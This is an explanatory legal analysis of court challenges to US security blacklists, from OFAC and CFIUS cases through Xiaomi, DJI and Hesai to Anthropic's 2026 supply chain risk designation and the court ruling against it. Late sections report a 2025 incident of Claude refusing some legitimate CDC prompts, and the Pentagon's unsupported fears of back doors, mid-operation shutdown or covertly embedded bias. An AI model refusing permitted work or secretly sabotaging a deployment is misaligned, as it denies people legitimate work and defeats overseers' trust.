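The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block property when a foreign threat creates a national emergency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush used it to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists and their supporters. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides whom to add to the blacklist.

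In February 2004 OFAC announced that it had blocked the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, a charity incorporated in the United States, while it investigated. OFAC gave no reasons, and the only item it specifically requested was a copy of a Koran that the charity had handed out. The charity had to guess at the charges. It correctly guessed that officials were interested in a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya, but it also mistakenly thought they objected to the Korans.

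Seven months later OFAC issued a press release that designated the charity and described the allegation about Chechnya. The charity asked for reconsideration in early 2005, received no answer and sued in 2007. In February 2008 OFAC redesignated it for three reasons. Two of them, which OFAC had never mentioned before, concerned the charity's ties to two designated men who had helped found it.

In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, Judge Graber (2012) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. She accepted that OFAC could freeze the charity's money without warning, since the charity might otherwise have moved it. But she held that a late and incomplete press release was not adequate notice, and that the government had no good reason to keep the charity guessing for four years.

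The Ninth Circuit also went further than the D.C. Circuit on secret evidence. OFAC could use classified material, but it had to consider ways to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. OFAC replied that such requests could overwhelm it because it had designated so many people. Graber observed that very few of them responded to OFAC at all, and that OFAC had written a three-page summary in another case.

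The Ninth Circuit nonetheless held that the due process violation was harmless and upheld the designation, according to a letter in which the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) told Congress it would not appeal to the Supreme Court. The district court had reasoned that the charity could not have avoided redesignation even with proper notice. The Ninth Circuit also found that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before blocking the assets, but sent the case back to determine whether any remedy was available.

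The two appeals courts treated similar failures differently. The D.C. Circuit rules against the government if the judges cannot tell what the target would have said, while the Ninth Circuit was willing to conclude that nothing the target said would have helped. A company that can sue in either circuit has reason to compare them, because the D.C. Circuit is more favorable on this point but the Ninth Circuit's rule on secret evidence is more generous.

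### Four wind farms in Oregon

*Ralls* extended these rules to an ordinary business deal and to a decision by the President. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Ralls Corporation, a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. On September 28, 2012, President Obama prohibited the purchase under the Defense Production Act and ordered Ralls to sell the companies (Squire Patton Boggs, *Ralls v. CFIUS*, 2014).

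Ralls could talk to the committee and submit evidence, but nobody told it what security concern its submissions needed to address. The district court dismissed its due process claim, holding that Ralls had no protected property interest (Gent 2016).

On appeal, the D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) that it could hear a constitutional complaint about the procedure even though a President had made the decision on security grounds. Ralls owned the project companies under Oregon law, so the government could not take them away without due process. According to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, the government owed Ralls notice of the intended action, the unclassified information behind it and a chance to rebut that information.

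The court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, and the government later produced documents. The court did not cancel Obama's order or ask whether the wind farms endangered anybody. The ruling was still an important change for companies because, as Squire Patton Boggs noted, no American appeals court had previously required the government to share evidence from a CFIUS review.

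### Thin files on Xiaomi and Luokung

The targets in the terrorism cases and in *Ralls* won on procedure. The first Chinese companies to defeat the Pentagon in court won because it had so little evidence against them.

Section 1237 of a 1999 defence statute required the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies". A company qualified if the Chinese military or a government ministry owned it, controlled it or was affiliated with it, or if an affiliate of the defence industry owned or controlled it. In November 2020, President Trump prohibited Americans from investing in listed companies, which made the label much more damaging. On January 14, 2021, in the last week of his first term, the Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi.

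The Pentagon's decision memorandum included two notable pieces of evidence: Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had received a government award as an "Outstanding Builder" of Chinese socialism, and the company planned to invest in 5G and AI, which a Pentagon report had described as essential to modern military operations. According to the Cato Institute, the Pentagon then simply declared that Xiaomi met the criteria. Neither fact shows that the Chinese military controlled or was affiliated with the company. Any large phone maker would invest in 5G, and an award to a businessman is weak evidence of who directs his business.

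On March 12, 2021, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington used the APA to issue a preliminary injunction in the company's favour. The investment ban would have taken effect three days later, according to Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*. The dispute lasted less than four months; JD Supra's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi* reports that the Pentagon agreed on May 11 to remove the company from its list of Chinese military companies.

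In May 2021, Contreras also suspended the ban for Luokung, a Chinese mapping company traded on Nasdaq. He again thought that the Pentagon had read "affiliated" too broadly and lacked evidence that the state or the military effectively controlled the company. Both decisions were preliminary, so they did not bind other judges, but they show that a court may examine a security label closely when the file consists of a few public facts and a conclusion.

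### Why DJI lost in 2025

Congress had meanwhile written a broader law, Section 1260H of the defence statute for 2021, which requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and they lose access to certain grants, contracts and loans from the Department of Energy. Congress expanded the criteria in 2024 and began requiring a published justification for each entry. The June 2026 edition added dozens of companies, including some in AI and robotics, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). That brought the list to 188, by the count in 肖's *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

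Under section 1260H, a company with no military ownership can still qualify as a Chinese military company if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company meets that definition if, for example, it knowingly receives Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes started by the country's military planners.

The Pentagon listed DJI, the world's leading maker of consumer drones, in October 2022. It rejected the company's request for removal and listed it again in January 2024 and January 2025, each time without warning. After the 2025 listing, it gave DJI a report explaining the decision. China's main economic planning agency had recognised the company as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", and the Pentagon inferred from a news article that DJI received tax breaks and subsidies as a result. DJI replied that the recognition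 had only made it eligible for them.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing. The outcome differed from Xiaomi's mostly because the statute had changed. Lei Jun's award did not establish an affiliation with the military, but official recognition that brings subsidies closely matches the newer definition. The evidence did not have to be especially damning. China's economic planning agency had recognised 1,636 enterprise technology centres like DJI's, and DJI alleged that Volkswagen and Nissan had them too.

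Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, agreed on August 14 that the Pentagon could reasonably infer the subsidies from the article. An agency must explain why it departs from its own earlier decisions, but he saw no duty to investigate every comparable carmaker before listing a drone company. That is sensible, since otherwise the Pentagon could never finish a list, but it leaves officials a great deal of choice about whom to pursue.

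The D.C. Circuit did reverse Friedman on one point. Both sides assumed that the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The report had a section on this, but officials had redacted everything but the heading. Friedman had pieced together an explanation from the government's briefs and other parts of the report instead of reading the classified version. A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the agency's own reasons, and nobody outside the government knew them. Garcia sent the case back for the district court to examine the classified version. DJI stayed on the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

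DJI also lost its due process claim, partly because its lawyers argued that the stigma largely prevented the company from pursuing its trade. DJI had lost some large customers, but by its own account it still led the market after several years on the list. It mentioned that it could no longer contract with the Pentagon but did not develop that as a separate argument, so the judges refused to consider it. Another Chinese company won with that argument four days later.

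### Hesai and the right to answer first

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with light and help cars steer themselves. The Pentagon listed it under section 1260H on January 31, 2024, without warning, and Hesai sued in May. The Pentagon then told the court that it had new information and would decide again. On October 15 it withdrew the listing and immediately issued another, with additional grounds and evidence. It had not shown Hesai any of the new material beforehand.

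Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025. He relied partly on an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a company that China had founded to supply its military with electronics. The Pentagon, blaming an administrative error, had added the article to the record three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). Friedman did not decide whether the Pentagon owed Hesai advance notice, because he thought the lack of notice was harmless.

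On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed him in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). The court considered only due process, so it did not decide whether Hesai is a Chinese military company. Harry Edwards, one of the other two judges, had also sat on the Iranian council's case 25 years earlier.

**Stigma and lost eligibility.** The Pentagon did not dispute that the label damaged Hesai's reputation, but argued that Hesai had lost nothing else because it could not name a contract, grant or loan it intended to seek. Garcia answered that disqualification was itself the loss, whatever Hesai planned to seek. In the Wisconsin liquor case, nobody had asked whether the banned resident planned to buy alcohol. Statutes automatically bar listed companies from certain contracts and financial assistance, which satisfied the "plus" part of the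 stigma-plus test.

Hesai had never disclaimed an interest in government work, and such work was not remote from its business, so the court left open whether a company with no conceivable use for a federal contract would lose. That question would rarely matter to an American supplier that already sells to the government, but it could matter to one that has publicly ruled out military customers.

The Pentagon's best argument for urgency was that a company with advance warning could hide the evidence by selling assets, creating new entities or disguising its owners. Companies do this, and one could change its structure while the secretary waits 30 days for a reply. But the government has to show why the particular company might do so. Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, so a letter would hardly have alerted it to the Pentagon's interest. The Pentagon did not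 identify any new reason for Hesai to hide evidence.

Government lawyers also cited a case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice. Garcia distinguished it because the owner of a yacht can sail it away. This distinction is also useful in cases other than Hesai's, since a target warned of a seizure can move money or a boat, but a ban on future contracts takes nothing that the target could move first. A software supplier with live access to military systems would be a harder case, because it might do damage after receiving the warning. The Pentagon would then need evidence about that supplier's access and likely conduct.

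**Harmlessness.** Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted or how this might have changed the Pentagon's decision, so the government argued that the company had suffered no harm. The D.C. Circuit followed the two Iranian cases and refused to assume that a response would have been useless. When an agency completely skips a required procedure, any uncertainty about the effect counts against the agency.

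Hesai may have had something persuasive to tell the Pentagon, even though it had plenty of time during the lawsuit to say what that was and did not. The October decision rested on new grounds, and a company argues differently to an undecided official, who can change the decision for any good reason, than to a judge reviewing a finished file, who can only ask whether the evidence was sufficient.

The court told the district court to send the matter back to the Pentagon but left the 2024 listing in force, explaining this only briefly. The Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June 2026, this time publishing its reasons. The new listing arguably weakened the security case for keeping the old one, but also made cancelling the old one less important. The court saw no reason to depart from its approach to the Iranian groups.

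Garcia held that the June listing did not make the lawsuit moot, because the old listing might still be harming Hesai's reputation and the Pentagon might again fail to give notice. If each annual list made challenges to the previous one moot, the Pentagon could avoid judicial review indefinitely, since *Hesai* took 22 months from the disputed decision to the appeal ruling.

Hesai welcomed the ruling and said it would present its case through the procedure the court required, according to 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026). The company remains on the list for now, but maintains that it makes civilian products and that the Pentagon had no proper basis for listing it.

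### Why the label usually survives

Eleven days before *Hesai*, a district judge had gone further and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the section 1260H label against another listed company while its case continued. The company, WuXi AppTec, is a Chinese firm that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the label to a scarlet letter. He found factual deficiencies in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

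| Case | Main fault the court found | Immediate effect on the government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| *National Council of Resistance* (2001) | No notice | Left in force |
| *People's Mojahedin* (2010) | Evidence disclosed too late | Left in force |
| *Al Haramain* (2012) | Late and incomplete notice | Upheld |
| *Ralls* (2014) | Unclassified evidence withheld | Left in force |
| *Xiaomi* (2021) | Weak evidence and explanation | Suspended |
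| *WuXi* (2026) | Factually deficient reasons | Suspended |
| *DJI* (2026) | Judge supplied a missing reason | Left in force |
| *Hesai* (2026) | No notice | Left in force |

The targets that proved only a procedural violation kept their labels, partly because judges generally defer to the government on security and partly because such a violation can be corrected. A secretary who failed to send a letter can send it, read the reply and lawfully reach the same decision, as happened to the Iranian groups in 2001. If the target is dangerous, removing the label in the meantime could do harm that the court is poorly placed to judge. The case for suspending a label is much stronger when the evidence is inadequate, because the government has then shown no good reason for it.

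Even the companies that won obtained only temporary orders, and the Pentagon, not a court, took Xiaomi off the list. An American AI company in the same position would therefore do well to challenge the statute and the evidence as well as the lack of notice, and to ask for an injunction before the penalty takes effect.

The usual remedy also gives officials little reason to follow the procedure the first time. If they skip the notice and lose, the target bears the label during both the lawsuit and the new proceedings. In 2001 Sentelle wrote that the court expected the Secretary of State to give similar groups due process in the future. The State Department did not do so in 2009, nor did the Pentagon for Hesai in 2024. By the time Garcia ruled in August 2026, the Pentagon had listed Hesai again, and he observed that it might already have repeated the mistake.

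## What the US government did to Anthropic in February and March 2026

Unlike Xiaomi, DJI and Hesai, Anthropic was an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance, and the armed forces were using its software when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

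Anthropic and the government agree on most of the events, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out as undisputed facts in August 2026. They disagree mainly about whether Anthropic could interfere with a military operation and whether it might want to.

### A cleared supplier

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a security clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic and the GSA, the government's purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

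Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that restricts what they may do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

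### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

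Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life.

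Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. The press quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the posts

Hegseth and Amodei met in Washington on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic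 to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The proposed remedies were opposites, since one would have removed Claude from military systems and the other would have kept it there, although a buyer can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's later recollection of defence leaders realising how much they relied on Anthropic.

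Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael accused Amodei of lying and of having a "God-complex". Michael also told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses that worried Anthropic, and that people had to trust the military to do the right thing. If so, the restrictions would have changed little for the Pentagon in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who could set them. But Amodei's main example of surveillance, using data that the government had bought, was legal, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented it.

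At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department of War. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

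A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and that it wanted a veto over military operations. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that, "effective immediately", no business working with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He wrote that the decision was "final" and that Anthropic had to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

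Anthropic replied that day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). The company had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the status of the talks, and it promised to challenge any designation in court. It assured defence contractors that they could still use Claude for everything except Pentagon contract work.

### How quickly agencies stopped using Claude

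Civilian agencies began to act within hours, before the Pentagon had prepared any written assessment of the risk.

| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| From February 27 | GSA | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies |
| | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced that it was ending all use |
| | State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic |
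| | Health and Human Services | Told staff that it would disable Claude |
| February 28 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| March 2 | Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
| March 3 | Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Early March | Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products in several offices |

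The Securities and Exchange Commission also withdrew Claude, Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The State Department's internal instruction gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS".

### The memorandum and the two designations

Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the supply chain risk from Anthropic on March 2, three days after Hegseth had called the decision final. The Pentagon had not identified any such risk before then. On March 3, the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended designating the company a supply chain risk.

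Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes the same day. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets him bar a supplier from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for technology more generally. He applied Section 4713 to every Anthropic product the Act covers and took every procurement action it allows.

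Anthropic received the notices on March 4. They took effect immediately, but the company did not see the memorandum until March 19, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). It had already filed two lawsuits on March 9, one for each statute.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable negotiation to "an unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons, in this order:

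- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the negotiations for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Its leadership questioned a permitted use of Claude during active military operations.

The courts later emphasised different parts of this history. The California court concluded in August that Anthropic's public criticism had driven the government's measures, while the D.C. Circuit said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract restrictions.

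The influence of a message that Amodei wrote to employees on February 27 is disputed. OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon that day, and Amodei called the safeguards in it "safety theater". He also attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its failure to support Trump. The Information, a technology news site, published the message on March 4, and Semafor reported that it infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out the threat. Its publication may have affected when they sent the notices, but it can't explain the determinations if Hegseth signed them on March 3, the date they bear. Amodei apologised for the message's tone on March 5.

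### The Pentagon's concerns and Anthropic's answers

Michael feared that a supplier which reserved the right to forbid certain uses could obstruct a commander during a fight. He later said that his reference to an "approval role" came from a December 4 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two prohibitions. Anthropic denied ever seeking an approval role and said it knew of no mission that its restrictions had affected.

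These accounts are compatible. Allowing exceptions by telephone is more flexible than a complete ban, but a commander would still have had to ask a company for permission. The Pentagon had reason to dislike that arrangement, although it could have avoided it by buying from another supplier.

The memorandum described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors, and Michael thought Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered that after delivering a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. The government offered no evidence of a back door. Its lawyers eventually backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models, which left the question of whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic.

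**Future updates.** Michael also warned that Claude's performance could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic replied that a deployed model doesn't change and that a new version has to replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it.

This answer resolves the concern about gradual drift but is less conclusive about deliberate changes before delivery, when Anthropic does control the model. The government later focused on the possibility that the company could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version. On a podcast in early March, for example, Michael said he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias". It is reasonable to ask whether testing would reveal such a bias, but in its file the Pentagon did not discuss the tests or explain why they would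 be inadequate.

Michael interpreted an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. He didn't name the executive or identify any attempt to stop the operation, and the file does not show whether the concern was about reliability, legality or morals. Before February 27, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

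Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that commercial safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it's weak evidence of sabotage.

### The removal order

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them on Pentagon work. The California court dates her memorandum March 5, but March 6 is probably right. CBS News, Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) and Anthropic's brief all give the later date, and journalists at both news organisations saw the document.

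The order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Davies could grant exemptions for critical missions that had no viable alternative. At the time, the military was using Claude in the war on Iran, mainly to sort and summarise intelligence reports, according to people familiar with the work who spoke to CBS News.

On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. A week later Davies issued an almost identical memorandum that no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). She may have wanted the removal to continue without depending on the blocked designation. The new memorandum also moved the deadline from September 2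 to September 29.

Contractors struggled to tell what the government had prohibited. Hegseth's post covered all business with Anthropic, but the notices concerned Pentagon procurement. According to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence, even to write software for a national security system.

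### What it cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled the agreement worth up to $200 million. More than one hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Its executives described the damage in court declarations, summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*:

| Loss or risk | Company's figure |
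|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
| Expected sales lost when a partner switched models for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| One contract paused | $15 million |
| One financial technology customer's contract, reduced | From $10 million to $5 million |
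| Revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-dependent customers | 50 to 100 percent at risk |
| Total revenue for 2026 | Possible reduction of "multiple billions of dollars" |

The individual deals are better evidence than the estimated total. Anthropic prepared the figures for a lawsuit in which it had to show serious harm, and its estimate of billions depended partly on how many customers would interpret the ban as broadly as possible. The March 26 order limited the immediate effects, so what the full set of measures would have cost is unknown. But the commercial deals show that the label affected customers outside defence, including banks and a financial technology company.

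### Talks during and after the ban

Negotiations continued after the designation. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," adding that he was running out of time. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei confirmed that the two sides had been discussing both a possible agreement and an orderly transition. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon replaced it.

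The Pentagon may have been using the designation as leverage, or Michael may have thought that the right contract would make the risk acceptable. The talks did not produce an agreement in March, though the Pentagon had a practical reason to want one. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that competing models could take months to come close to Claude in warfare.

In April the government's interest shifted to Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos to defend computer systems against attack. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access to the model. On April 17 Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, news organisations reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos,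 and that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

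## The San Francisco ruling: why the first designation was struck down

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in San Francisco. On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures against the company, and on August 27 she cancelled the designation in a 59-page judgment. She had no power over the separate section 4713 exclusion, which only the D.C. Circuit can review and which stayed in force throughout.

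### The March injunction

Anthropic obtained its injunction 17 days after it sued. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the Pentagon from enforcing Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's post of February 27 or the formal designation. It also barred the other agencies from carrying out President Trump's instruction to stop using Anthropic's technology. Judge Lin used section 705 of the APA to postpone the effective date of the Pentagon's measures, and she set Anthropic's bond at $100. She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to suspend it.

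In the accompanying opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) compared the measures with the problem they were supposed to solve. The president's ban barred even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. Under Hegseth's ban, a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not be a defence contractor. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could just stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She also described the president's directive as "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process" (quoted in Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic Litigation Update*). Ordinary debarment comes with notice and usually ends within three years.

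Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. He also said the administration still viewed Anthropic as a supply chain risk pending appeal, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities as Anthropic sues*. The government appealed on April 2, Axios reported, but never asked for an emergency stay. That choice weakened its position in August, because by then it had obeyed the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

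In June both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if nobody genuinely disputes the important facts. Lin heard their arguments on July 30, and Parloff (2026) covered the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

### What section 3252 allows

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. The Secretary may exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion can also cover components the Pentagon buys for those systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that the section does not let the Secretary exclude a company from other agencies or order every defence contractor to stop working with it.

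The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The definition covers every stage of a system's life, from design to maintenance. In its 2012 instructions for using the power, the Pentagon described the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

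The statute does not give the supplier a hearing first. Instead, the Secretary must take three steps before excluding it:

- consult procurement officials or other relevant officials
- make a written finding that national security requires the exclusion and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available"
- notify the relevant congressional committees, explaining which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they were inadequate

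The Pentagon's own regulations add a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin thought Congress had a good reason for using internal checks instead of a hearing. The expected targets were foreign saboteurs, who generally have no due process rights or would be unlikely to use them. But she was unwilling to treat the checks as formalities, because they are the main protection against a mistake when a supplier cannot respond before the decision.

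### A boycott announced on social media

Hegseth's post barred any company that did business with the military from conducting commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this. They argued that the court had nothing to review, because Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no power to give.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the ban was final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. Hegseth headed the department, had called the decision final, and had told contractors to comply immediately. The Pentagon could also enforce the ban without announcing a penalty, by giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it. Its freedom to choose suppliers under *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* made that threat more credible.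 Several law firms had warned their clients to reconsider doing business with Anthropic.

The government's argument would have given the most protection to the most clearly unlawful orders, since an official with no authority to issue an order could say that nobody should have taken it literally. The argument might have been more convincing if Hegseth had withdrawn the ban, but he never did. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against the ban and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

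The same post directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin called it a close question whether that instruction was final action by itself. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had already decided and only the paperwork remained. The government replied that the instruction had no legal effect until the Pentagon completed the formal process. Lin did not resolve the dispute, because she found the completed designation unlawful as well. A post can therefore count as final action, but a company has a weaker case if the official still has to take a formal step before anything changes.

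### Who counts as an adversary

Michael argued in his four-page memorandum that Anthropic's contract restrictions would give the company an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that reading. The definition concerns covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Senate report on the 2010 law similarly described the danger that suppliers might introduce counterfeit or malicious code.

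In court the government offered a better theory, that open hostility can warn of covert action. Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government argued that if Anthropic could not get its way in negotiations, it might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future model. The statute requires only a *risk* of sabotage, so the Pentagon does not have to wait for an attack. The government added that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise.

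Lin found the designation unjustified even with maximum deference, because the Pentagon had given no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. Many defence software vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Lin reasoned that if losing trust in a vendor were enough to justify a designation, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute's limits would mean nothing.

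This is probably the most important part of the judgment, and it is open to dispute. Lin has good grounds for saying that refusing a contract term is not sabotage, but it is harder to say how much evidence a prediction of sabotage needs. An AI developer's values influence how its models behave, so the Pentagon has more reason to care about them than about a tyre supplier's opinions. But the Pentagon still needed to connect those values to a likelihood of secret interference and explain why its own tests would miss the result, and it did neither in its file.

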